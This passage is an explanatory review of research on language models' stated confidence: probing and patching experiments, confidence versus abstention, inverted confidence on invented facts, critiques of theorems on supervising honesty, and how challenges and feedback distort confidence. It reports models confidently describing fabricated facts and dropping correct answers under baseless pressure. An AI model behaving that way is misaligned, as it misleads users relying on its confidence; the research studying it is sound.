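Training to predict text gives a reason to expect a model's answer probabilities to be informative, but no such reason for its stated confidence. The model writes "95%" token by token, like any other text, and post-training has changed which tokens it favours. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that such a figure depends both on whether the model registers its own uncertainty and on whether it expresses that uncertainty accurately.

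Researchers have found evidence for three interpretations of stated confidence. It might estimate how likely the answer is to be correct, in which case it should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It might instead reflect how likely the model is to keep its answer rather than later withdraw it. Or it might be a style learned from confident human writing and from people who rewarded it, in which case a model could sound as sure about an invented fact as about a real one.

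### An estimate formed with the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model has anything resembling a confidence level before someone asks for one, which would suggest that stated confidence is more than a manner of speaking. The test relies on the fact that a language model's activity at each position in a text depends only on the text up to that point. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question, its own earlier answer, a line break, and then a request to choose a confidence level from a list of phrases. Because the line break comes before the request, any activity there that controls the later rating must have formed with the answer.

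The researchers intervened in three ways:

1. As in the abstention experiment on the same model, they added or subtracted the average difference in activity between high- and low-confidence answers, but only at a single position. At the line break, this raised or lowered the rating that the model went on to give. At the very next token it had no effect.
2. They copied the activity at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two high-confidence questions did not lower it in this way.
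3. They cut off the position where the model writes its rating from earlier parts of the text. With a short prompt, cutting it off from the line break changed up to 21% of ratings. Cutting it off from the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did.

Together, these results suggest that the model mostly retrieves an assessment it has already made. But the third result depends on the prompt. Cutting off the line break had no effect with the longer list of phrases, perhaps because the information could also travel through the roughly 100 tokens of instructions.

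The stored assessment contains more than the answer probability. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's activity after the answer explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But Gemma's stated confidence was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than its length-corrected answer probability (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75), so much of the extra variation may be unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

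The best figures for stated confidence as an estimate are those of Meyer and colleagues, in whose trivia test it ranked answers much better than sampling agreement did. Repeated errors explain most of the gap for DeepSeek Flash, where the AUROCs were 0.956 and 0.765. Four of its nine errors had unanimous support, so right answers could at best tie with them. Even if every right answer had unanimous support, the AUROC of agreement would have been

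(5 × 1 + 4 × ½) / 9 = 0.78

Stated confidence must therefore have been lower for at least some of the errors that DeepSeek Flash kept repeating. This is good evidence that stated confidence contained information about correctness that repetition did not. The size of the advantage is uncertain, however, because the two models made only 17 errors in total.

Stated confidence also seems to depend on having an answer to evaluate. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence about mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.500 when stated before it solved them and 0.791 when stated afterwards, though the gains for factual recall were modest.

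### Readiness to stand by an answer

An internal state that forms with the answer and controls the confidence rating could still track something other than correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested whether stated confidence predicts what the model will do with its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

The design comes from experiments on rodents, in which an animal chooses a side according to a smell and then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up. In the first phase, which did not mention abstention, a model answered a multiple-choice question. In a separate request, it rated how likely its answer was to be correct, using either ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or a number from 0 to 100. In the second phase, the model saw the question and its answer again and chose whether to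 give the answer to a user or abstain. The model was told to be cautious and that some questions had no correct option.

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered 2,000 factual questions with four options each and 500 science and engineering questions with ten, all without written reasoning. Accuracy ranged from 54% to 65% on the factual questions and from 29% to 49% on the science and engineering questions. Across the eight combinations of model and question set, the models abstained on 6% to 83% of questions, always more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

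Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for each signal, one for separating right answers from wrong ones and one for separating answers the model kept from those it withdrew. The difference between them is

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 |
| Stated confidence, ten phrases | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
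| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 |

Answer probability predicted both outcomes about equally well, with a median gap of 0.02. Stated confidence generally predicted abstention better, with a median gap of 0.13 when expressed in phrases and 0.20 when expressed in numbers. The pattern remained when Kumaran removed the call for caution from the instructions.

As Kumaran recognizes, a positive gap can arise even when confidence measures only correctness. Suppose a model's stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, at 80% for half its answers and 60% for the other half, and the model withdraws every answer below 70%. Its confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But some of the 80% answers are wrong and most of the 60% answers are right, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.62. The gap between the two AUROCs is 0.38.

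To test this explanation, Kumaran subtracted from each stated confidence the value expected from a straight-line fit to answer probability. If answers with a certain probability usually get a stated confidence of 80%, and the model gives one of them 90%, the remainder is +10 points. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder is noise and should predict nothing. If stated confidence also reflects the model's readiness to stand by its answer, the remainder should predict abstention but not correctness.

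The results for the ten-phrase scale matched the second prediction. After answer probability was removed from stated confidence, the remainder predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49. When stated confidence was instead removed from answer probability, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

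This test works only if the noise in the rating does not carry over into the decision, and it may carry over. The two requests are identical up to and including the answer, and the models ran without random sampling, so the internal activity just after the answer is the same in both. If a model misjudges an answer at that point, for instance because a name looks familiar, the misjudgement can both raise its stated confidence and make it keep the answer. The remainder would then predict abstention but not correctness, as Kumaran found, even though the model was only estimating correctness badly.

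Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate can still count as confidence. The experiment shows that part of stated confidence predicts what the model will do but does not help identify errors. Whether that part is readiness or a mistaken estimate makes little difference to a user who wants to know which answers to check.

Measurements inside Gemma 4 are similarly ambiguous. Kumaran recorded the activity just after the answer, before the model had seen any request to keep or withdraw it, and trained one linear probe to predict the later decision and another to predict whether the answer was correct. The decision probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 and the correctness probe only 0.66, and the two relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity. But the decision would be easier to predict than correctness even if the model based it purely on an estimate of correctness, because the model computes the decision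 from this activity, while correctness also depends on facts the model may never have learned.

A further experiment in Gemma 4 supports a causal connection between stated confidence and abstention. Kumaran took the pattern of activity that separates high from low stated confidence and removed the part it shared with answer probability. Shifting the model's activity towards the low-confidence end of the remaining pattern made it abstain more often. The pattern for answer probability, with the shared part removed, also affected abstention, so the decision to abstain seems to depend on both signals.

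Kumaran found similar gaps in four models that reason before answering. Stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median gap of 0.16. However, answer probability was a weaker measure for comparison here, because nearly all the probability sits on one answer after a long chain of reasoning. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than answer probability did in four of the seven combinations where answer probability was available. The advantage of answer probability that the fifth hypothesis predicts therefore appears when these models answer directly, but not reliably when they reason first.

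### Confidence in invented facts

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked four assistant models of 4 to 8 billion parameters how confident they were in their answers. The models tended to state higher confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, with AUROC ranging from 0.28 to 0.36, below the 0.5 expected by chance. This result is unexpected whether stated confidence is an estimate of being correct or a readiness to stand by the answer.

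Much of the difference from ordinary trivia comes from the questions. The main set has 100 questions with known answers and 100 with none. The answerable ones include 20 about strange but true facts, such as that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings. The unanswerable ones ask about invented people, papers, historical events and citations, or about things nobody could know, such as future events. The models were most confident when describing plausible inventions, such as a medical syndrome with a made-up name. They were moderately confident about true facts and less confident about private or future matters.

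Mason and Anand's explanation is that training rewards fluent, coherent text. An invented syndrome is easy to describe fluently because the description doesn't have to match any real details, while an obscure fact requires the model to find particular ones. The models would then be imitating how people write when they know something, without having the knowledge.

The exact figures need caution because Mason and Anand may have scored stated confidence by the type of question rather than by whether the response was correct. In their appendix, they judge the other signals by how well these separate questions that have answers from questions that don't. If they did the same with stated confidence, a correct reply such as "No such treaty exists", given with 95% confidence, would count as evidence of inversion. Such replies must have been common. The models responded correctly to 75.8% of the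 main set, so even if they got every answerable question right, at least 51.6% of their responses to unanswerable ones were correct. The paper describes high confidence in fabrications, which suggests that the researchers compared correct responses with fabricated ones, but it gives few details of how they collected the ratings.

Mason and Anand recommend a signal from outside the text, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how widely the probability is spread. It had an AUROC of 0.757, while no single feature of the text, such as length, exceeded 0.70. But this signal was also reversed for citations. Invented references had low entropy, because the format is easy to imitate, and real ones had higher entropy. A signal outside the text can therefore also mislead when an invention follows a familiar pattern.

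### Do the impossibility theorems rule out honest confidence?

Mason and Anand go further and argue that nobody can make a model reliably honest while its supervisors see only text. They offer two theorems. The first has four premises:

1. The chance that the model gives each response depends only on the question.
2. An honest model gives the correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the question has an answer, and abstains with a probability of at least 1 − ε if it has none. Here ε is the rate of failure that one is willing to accept.
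3. Some question has an answer in one possible world and none in another.
4. ε is less than 0.5.

Their example is "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In one world the study exists, and in the other it does not. The model receives the same question in both, so by the first premise its probabilities are the same in both. To be honest in both worlds, it would need

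P(correct answer) + P(abstain) ≥ 2(1 − ε)

When ε is 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.8. The two responses are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, and no such model exists.

The mathematics is correct, but the second premise excludes a model that states a probability. Suppose a model is often asked about obscure studies it has no record of, and its best guess is right 5% of the time. It can give that guess with 5% confidence in both worlds and be perfectly calibrated. If it also gives 90% confidence to its answers about famous studies, and those are right 90% of the time, its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones too. Weather forecasters face the same limit, because the same morning sky can come before rain or sunshine. They can't be nearly certain of rain on exactly the days when it falls, but a forecaster who says "30%" can still be honest.

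The first and third premises also limit the theorem because they hold the model fixed while the world changes. If Dr. Yamamoto had published the study, the model's training text might have mentioned it. The theorem therefore applies only where the training text would have been the same either way. Its proof doesn't depend on what the supervisor sees, although Mason and Anand present the theorem as a limit on supervisors who see only text. It would apply equally to a model that published all its token probabilities, as long as the model was given only the question.

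A model that can look things up escapes the first theorem, as Mason and Anand accept, so their second one asks whether such a model could learn to be honest. It also has four premises:

1. The model sees retrieved documents as well as the question, so it could behave differently in the two worlds.
2. A supervisor rewards its responses but can check only those that cost less than a fixed budget to verify.
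3. Some plausible invention costs more than the budget to check in both worlds, so the supervisor sees the same text and has no verdict in either.
4. Training changes the model only according to what the supervisor observes.

The supervisor therefore gives the invention the same reward in both worlds, and that reward changes the model in the same way. Mason and Anand conclude that the model must end up behaving the same way in both, so it cannot learn to answer in one and abstain in the other.

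A computer-checked proof covers the identical changes, but the final step, which Mason and Anand describe as informal, does not follow. This is because the model reads different documents in the two worlds, and the same change to its internal numbers can affect its responses to each document differently.

Training on checkable questions is a second possible solution. Suppose supervisors can check a thousand questions about well-indexed studies. They reward the model for answering when its documents contain the study, and for abstaining or stating low confidence when they do not. The model might learn a general rule and apply it to the Dr. Yamamoto case, even if nobody checks that case. The theorem does not rule this out, because it considers only the reward for the response that nobody can check. Mason and Anand also limit the theorem to supervision while a model is in use, when checking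 has to fit a budget for each question, and exclude retraining.

We would need experiments to find out whether the rule carries over. Kadavath and colleagues' results suggest that it might not always, since a model trained on trivia to predict its own success was much worse at predicting it on story completion. The second theorem's central idea is also sound. If nobody can check some kind of answer, and raters prefer a plausible answer to "I don't know", their rewards will favour making things up and sounding confident.

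Neither theorem explains inverted confidence. If the text gave no clue to whether a model was making up its answer, the model's stated confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5. At 0.30, the ratings did contain information, because a supervisor could reverse them and get 0.70. Reversing them would help in practice only if confidence were inverted on every kind of question, and it is not inverted on ordinary trivia.

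### Recent frontier models

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) tested five models at or near the frontier in mid-2026 and, for comparison, GPT-4o from 2024. Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 had written short answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The models had to match each answer to its author's age and gender and state their confidence. Lee chose answers that go against stereotypes. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, and the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets.

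The table gives accuracy and confidence when the models received no information about where the texts came from. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The correlations between confidence and correctness combine this version of the task with three others, which added a description of the source or a hint about how people adapt their writing.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Correlation |
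|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.015 |

Only Claude Fable 5 tended to be more confident when it was right, and only slightly. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence did not distinguish its correct matches from its incorrect ones. It was much more accurate and far less overconfident than GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, and it sometimes declined to guess, which GPT-4o never did.

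Lee concludes that stated confidence was more a trait of the model than a signal about the answer. This is consistent with stated confidence being a learned manner of speaking, as are the explanations the models gave when Lee revealed the correct ages and asked for them. DeepSeek V4 used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, and opened 108 of them by thanking the user. It had also been the least accurate and most confident of the six models, so its fluent self-criticism was not a sign of good judgement.

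These results cannot support a general claim about frontier models. Lee's 3,225 scored responses concern the same three texts, so a model that misreads one of them repeats the error dozens of times. The misleading texts make confident errors likely because their evidence suggests the wrong answer. The correlations also tend to be small when confidence barely varies, a weakness eyewitness researchers found in their own correlations. DeepSeek V4's ratings had a standard deviation of only five points on a 100-point scale.

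AI companies rarely publish calibration figures for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results for dozens of capability and safety tests but no calibration figures, though they note that they may have missed isolated cases elsewhere. OpenAI's report on the much older GPT-4 did include calibration figures.

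Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section on factual hallucinations but none devoted to calibration. It reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that it had to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was lower by less than the margin of error.

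Such figures show how readily a model answers, but not how well its confidence ranks its answers. Mythos 5.1's confidence may have been just as informative, with a lower threshold for answering, or it may have become a worse guide to which answers were doubtful. Readers could distinguish these possibilities if Anthropic published the model's accuracy at several levels of confidence, or an AUROC.

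### Why results range from near-perfect to inverted

Put side by side, the AUROCs for stated confidence look contradictory.

| Study | Questions | Models | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | Trivia | DeepSeek Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.956, 0.937 |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Trivia | Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 |
| Kumaran | Hard multiple-choice questions | Four models without reasoning | 0.51 to 0.68 |
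| Mason and Anand | Half with no answer | Four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.28 to 0.36 |

The mix of questions can produce such a range even with a single model. Suppose a set combines ordinary questions with questions about invented subjects, and the model wrongly supplies an answer to each of the latter. All the right answers then come from the ordinary questions, and

overall AUROC = s × A + (1 − s) × B

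where s is the share of wrong answers that come from ordinary questions. A is the AUROC for separating right answers from ordinary errors, and B is the AUROC for separating them from inventions. If A is 0.9 and B is 0.1, a set with no invented subjects gives 0.9. If three-quarters of the errors are inventions, the result is 0.3. The model and its way of stating confidence are the same in both cases. Questions that are obviously unanswerable, such as what the weather will be next Thursday, would have the opposite effect if the model guessed at them with low confidence.

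Question difficulty may also affect how informative stated confidence is. The two middle studies in the table both tested Gemma 3 27B with similar scales of confidence phrases, and its confidence was more informative on trivia than on the harder questions. But the trivia experiment used free-form answers and the later one used multiple choice, so the answer format could also have caused the difference.

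The models also differ in more than size. In Meyer and colleagues' study, two recent models did far better than Gemma 3 on questions from the same trivia collection. But the recent models in Lee's study did badly on a task with misleading evidence, so a newer model's confidence is not necessarily informative on every task.

Wording has smaller effects, but they can still change decisions. Meyer and colleagues reworded the request in two ways, by paraphrasing it and by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. The stated figures changed by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek Flash's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Claude Sonnet 5's from 0.959 to 0.927, so neither wording was better in general.

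Lee's study suggests that asking about alternatives has a larger effect. When DeepSeek V4 had to choose one of three authors for each text, it reported 88% confidence on average. When it had to divide 100% among the three, the average entropy of its figures was 1.11 bits (an even split would give 1.58). This means that the author it rated most likely got an average probability of at most about 73%. Asking the model to consider every option apparently made it less confident but no more accurate.

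Many models almost always state high confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had three reasoning models answer many mathematics questions, sampling ten answers to each. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and confidence was concentrated on a few high values for both wrong and right answers.

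This habit puts a ceiling on discrimination. If a model gives its highest rating to a share t of its right answers and a share u of its wrong ones, then

AUROC ≤ (1 − u) + tu / 2

because two answers with the top rating can only tie. A model that gives 100% to all its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones cannot exceed 0.55. In Kumaran's experiment, Gemma 4 rated more than 98% of its answers to the ten-option questions at exactly 100. Over half of those answers were wrong, so its AUROC could not have been above about 0.52, however well it chose the few exceptions.

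High ratings don't harm the ranking if they still differ between right and wrong answers, as 99% and 95% do, but rounding to a few common numbers removes such differences. ECE can fail to reveal this problem. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence, agreement among answers and a signal from internal activity had nearly the same ECE, between 0.036 and 0.043. But agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, so it distinguished much better between answers with different chances of being right. In Meyer and colleagues' study, stated confidence did better than agreement. Neither signal is reliably better, so anyone using one has to test it on the model, wording and kind of question involved.

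## How earlier answers, challenges and feedback change confidence

During a conversation, a model computes its confidence from text that includes its own earlier answers and the user's replies. Researchers have tested whether each of these changes the model's confidence without a matching change in accuracy.

### The model's own earlier answer

A model's first answer normally stays in the conversation, so the model processes it again with every later message. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how this affects confidence. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. The model chose correctly about three times in four. The researchers rescaled its probabilities to match its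 accuracy as closely as possible, then recorded the probability it gave to its choice.

They then asked for a final answer in a second message, and varied three things:

1. The model saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place.
2. A second model, which the researchers had invented, recommended the same answer, the opposite answer or nothing.
3. The message gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% (no better than a coin toss) to 100%.

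Averaged over every kind of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. Trials in which the adviser recommended nothing isolate the effect of showing the answer, because the model had no new information and its confidence in that answer should not have changed. In these trials, average confidence stayed almost exactly the same when the answer was hidden, but rose by 21 points when it was visible, and Gemma never switched. The visible answer was no more likely to be right than before, so the whole rise came from showing it.

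Gemma was still using the question, not just copying the visible answer. The researchers tested this with a very easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, and replaced the model's right answer with the wrong one. Gemma then changed the visible answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was the one it had given. The effect was about as large for invented cities, whose latitudes the researchers had listed in the prompt, which suggests that it doesn't occur because text in the conversation outweighs what the model learned in training.

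The effect apparently depended on whose answer it was, since it disappeared only when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different method. They gave six models multiple-choice questions, each with a proposed answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The proposed answer appeared either in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. The table shows how many points higher the models' average confidence was when the answer appeared in the model's turn. They also ran the test on OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.2.

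| Signal | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated confidence, percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Stated confidence, seven-step verbal scale | 26.8 | 22.2 |

A model that simply deferred to users would have shown the opposite pattern. The gap also appeared on school mathematics, on questions about common misconceptions, and on factual questions without listed options, where it averaged between 7.5 and 19.6 points. Some of the gap for percentages may come from the wording, since the prompt used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

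In the main experiment, the researchers supplied all four options in turn instead of using answers the models had chosen, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the signal, the total averaged about 135% to 243% when the options appeared in the user's message and about 198% to 315% when they appeared in the model's turn.

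As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, then asking for confidence. This lowered the ECE, but so would almost anything that reduced confidence, because only a quarter of the answers were right and average confidence was far higher. They did not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the remedy makes errors easier to find. One result suggests it might, since some wrong answers got a confidence close to zero when presented as the user's but as much as 60% when they appeared in the model's turn.

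### Advice against the answer

Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's reaction to advice with that of an ideal observer who applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. Let c be the model's first confidence and a the adviser's stated accuracy. If there are two options and the adviser recommends the other one, then

new confidence in the first answer = c(1 − a) / (c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a)

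When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far, on average, as Bayes' rule allows. Supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far, which is close to ideal. Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its confidence should fall 17 points, to 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%. At Gemma's ratio it would fall 43 points, to 37%, and the model would switch answers. If the same adviser agreed, confidence should rise to 90%, and at Gemma's ratio it would reach 91%.

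The formula also implies that the model should give up its answer only if its initial confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. When its answer was hidden, Gemma gave it up much too easily.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch below a confidence of | Usually switched below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

On questions with two options, Gemma usually followed an adviser who was right 50% of the time, unless Gemma's own confidence was above 77%. Such an adviser provides no information, so the advice should never have changed Gemma's answer.

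In an ordinary conversation the first answer is visible, so the two effects work against each other. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 9 points above the ideal when the answer was visible and 30 points below it when the answer was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that opposing advice still had about twice the effect it should have had, but the boost from seeing the answer more than offset this. When a user disputes an answer, the model may therefore keep it too often or change it too easily, depending on how the two effects balance on that question.

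Kumaran and colleagues also found both effects in GPT-4o. They fitted a statistical model based on these effects to factual questions with four options, and it also predicted Gemma's confidence on school mathematics problems quite closely. But all the models they tested are now old, and the smallest, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, did not follow the advice at all.

Opposition does not always make a model doubt itself. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate policy in 60 debates. After each of three rounds, both debaters privately rated their chance of winning. The two chances should add up to 100%, but both sides expected to win. Each debater had just written several arguments for its own side, which may have raised its confidence more than the opponent's arguments lowered it.

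### Why low confidence after a challenge is a weak warning

The Bayesian standard assumes that the adviser is as accurate as the message claims, but the adviser did not exist. In the trials with opposing advice, the advice contradicted every answer Gemma had given, right or wrong. It therefore gave no information about which answers were correct, and about 75% of them still were. Even an ideal observer who believed the message would have lost confidence with no change in accuracy. It was reasonable to believe the message, but the resulting fall in confidence was still contamination.

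Opposing advice can make low confidence a poor warning of error. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma abandoned 85% of its answers after opposing advice. If 75 of every 100 first answers were right, at most 25 of the 85 abandoned answers were wrong, so at least 60 of them (71%) were right. On a question with two options, abandoning an answer generally means that its probability has fallen below 50%. Most of the answers in which Gemma had lost confidence were therefore correct, and they were hardly more likely to be wrong than its answers in general.

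When the answer was visible, Gemma abandoned only 39% of its answers. By the same reasoning, at least 14 of every 39 abandoned answers, or 36%, were right. The true share was probably higher, because the calculation assumes that Gemma abandoned every wrong answer. These rates are averages over all levels of stated accuracy, including 100%, where a model that accepts the adviser's description ought to switch.

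A challenged model can lose confidence in answers that were right. The usual problem with witnesses is different, because praise raises their confidence and fewer of the mistaken ones remain unsure. The model's loss of confidence is also a problem for the hypothesis that low confidence is the safer signal. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Cash advises users that when a chatbot admits low confidence, it is a good sign that its answer cannot be trusted. Gemma's results concern answer probabilities, not stated confidence, but they suggest limiting this advice to confidence the model reports before anyone disputes its answer.

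### Confidence in the replacement answer

When a model gives up an answer, its confidence shifts to another one. In the example above, confidence in the first answer fell from 80% to 37%, so confidence in the other option must have risen from 20% to 63%. If the adviser's disagreement contained no information, the other option still had only a 20% chance of being right, so the model is now underconfident by 43 points in the answer it gave up and overconfident by 43 points in the one it adopted.

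Kumaran and colleagues tracked confidence in the first answer, whereas Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measured confidence in the model's current answer. They asked three assistant models with 7 to 9 billion parameters short factual questions, then challenged the answers with messages drawn at random from eight types. One type was "Are you certain about that?", another called the answer stupid, and a third suggested a specific wrong answer. The models received these messages whether or not they had been right, so a challenge was not evidence of an error.

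Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models, changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but its confidence did not fall accordingly. In 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose after the challenge, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

The table shows the ECE before and after one challenge. Each figure is an average over the three models and three sets of questions, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' reported results.

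| Signal | First answer | After one challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, corrected for length | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Stated confidence | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| P(True) | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.26 | 0.29 |

All four signals got worse after the challenge. Stated confidence and answer probability deteriorated by the same amount in this experiment, although stated confidence might have been expected to be more sensitive to challenges because Kumaran found that it partly tracks whether a model will keep its answer. Answer probability was better calibrated both before and after the challenge.

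Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by only about 3 points on average for Gemma 2 9B, compared with about 10 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, so the harm depends a good deal on the model. ECE does not measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

Another comparison in the same paper provides some of the best evidence for testing confidence in a fresh conversation. Zhang and colleagues took the answers that the models had reached after one or more challenges and recomputed each answer's probability with only the original question as context. The table compares the two sets of probabilities for trivia questions.

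| Model | First answer, full conversation | After one challenge, full conversation | First answer, question only | After one challenge, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 | 0.264 | 0.076 | 0.081 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.241 | 0.334 | 0.236 | 0.247 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.102 | 0.155 | 0.092 | 0.103 |

Removing the conversation prevented almost all of the deterioration in calibration, even though the models had given the answers under pressure. For Llama, the ECE of answers from the fifth turn was still only 0.094. The challenges seem to have distorted the models' confidence only within the conversation where they occurred. A user who has argued with a model can therefore open a new conversation and ask about the latest answer there. This does not fix confidence that was poorly calibrated from the start, as Qwen's figures show.

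Earlier turns in a conversation can also help predict whether an answer is right. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to estimate, from a model's internal activity during the conversation, how often answers like the current one were right. In one example, a model was asked about the first king of the House of Lancaster. It answered "Henry IV" and repeated that answer after two challenges, while the network's estimate rose from 65% to 69% and then 75%. When the model then switched to "Henry of Grosmont", the estimate fell to 44%. Keeping an answer when challenged may therefore be a sign that it is right.

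For trivia answers given after one challenge, the network reduced Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.264 to 0.023. Llama's Brier score over whole conversations improved much less, from 0.222 to 0.200, so right and wrong answers were still hard to tell apart by confidence.

*Not One Belief* (2026) tested whether evidence from the user corrects errors that a model has already repeated when asked again. In its data, evidence corrected these errors only when it contained the words of the right answer. The paper also cites Lathkar's finding that, on questions requiring several facts, confirming one of the facts can increase the rate of confident wrong answers, and the rate falls only once the evidence is complete.

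### True feedback over many questions

Feedback that is always true might make a model's confidence more accurate, because the model can learn which kinds of answer it tends to get wrong. Ranjan and colleagues tested this on six models with their word-pair task, in which a model judges which words it made up and which the user supplied. The models rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 6. In half of the conversations, the models were told at the start of each new message whether their previous judgement was right. The models made 72,000 judgements in total.

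Feedback changed which words the models got right but hardly changed how many. Accuracy on words the user had supplied fell from 76% to 57%, while accuracy on words the models had made up rose from 38% to 57%. The average of the two fell from 57.4% to 56.6%.

Ranjan and colleagues then compared confidence in right and wrong judgements within each conversation. The average rating was 0.06 points higher for right judgements without feedback and 0.06 points lower with it. Both differences are statistically clear because the comparison covers more than 4,500 conversations, but each is only about 1% of the range of the 1-to-6 scale, too small to be useful. Even without feedback, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy in this task, so there was very little relationship for feedback to weaken.

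Feedback affected some models more than the average suggests. With feedback, Llama 3.3 70B became better at telling the two kinds of word apart in the shorter conversations, yet the AUROC of its confidence was only 0.34. Ranjan and colleagues trace this apparent strong inversion to a difference in confidence between the two kinds of word. Among words the user had supplied, Llama's confidence was a better guide to accuracy with feedback than without it. A single AUROC for two kinds of question can be misleading, as in tests that mix real and invented subjects. With feedback, Gemma 3 12B began to mix up the two sources systematically, so reversing its judgements would have made them more accurate.

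Unlike an officer's praise after a lineup, this feedback was true and concerned earlier judgements, not the one the model was about to rate. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether models learn from their record than of how they react to approval.

A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that splitting a task over several messages can change how confidence relates to accuracy, even without feedback. When Gemma 3 12B judged a word and rated its confidence in a single reply, confidence rose with accuracy (rank correlation 0.77). When it did so over several messages, the correlation was −0.28. Each figure comes from only 144 judgements, and several other models made too few errors for a comparison. Still, the reversal is a reason to ask for confidence in the same reply as the answer, or at least to test whether a separate request changes the result.

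### Reasoning and rating together

A model that reasons before it answers adds a great deal of its own text to the conversation. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that combining this work with a confidence rating makes the rating worse. They studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and looked for two patterns in the models' internal activity:

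1. The confidence direction is the average activity when the model states high confidence, minus the average when it states low confidence.
2. The accuracy direction is the average activity on questions the model usually gets right, minus the average on questions it usually gets wrong.

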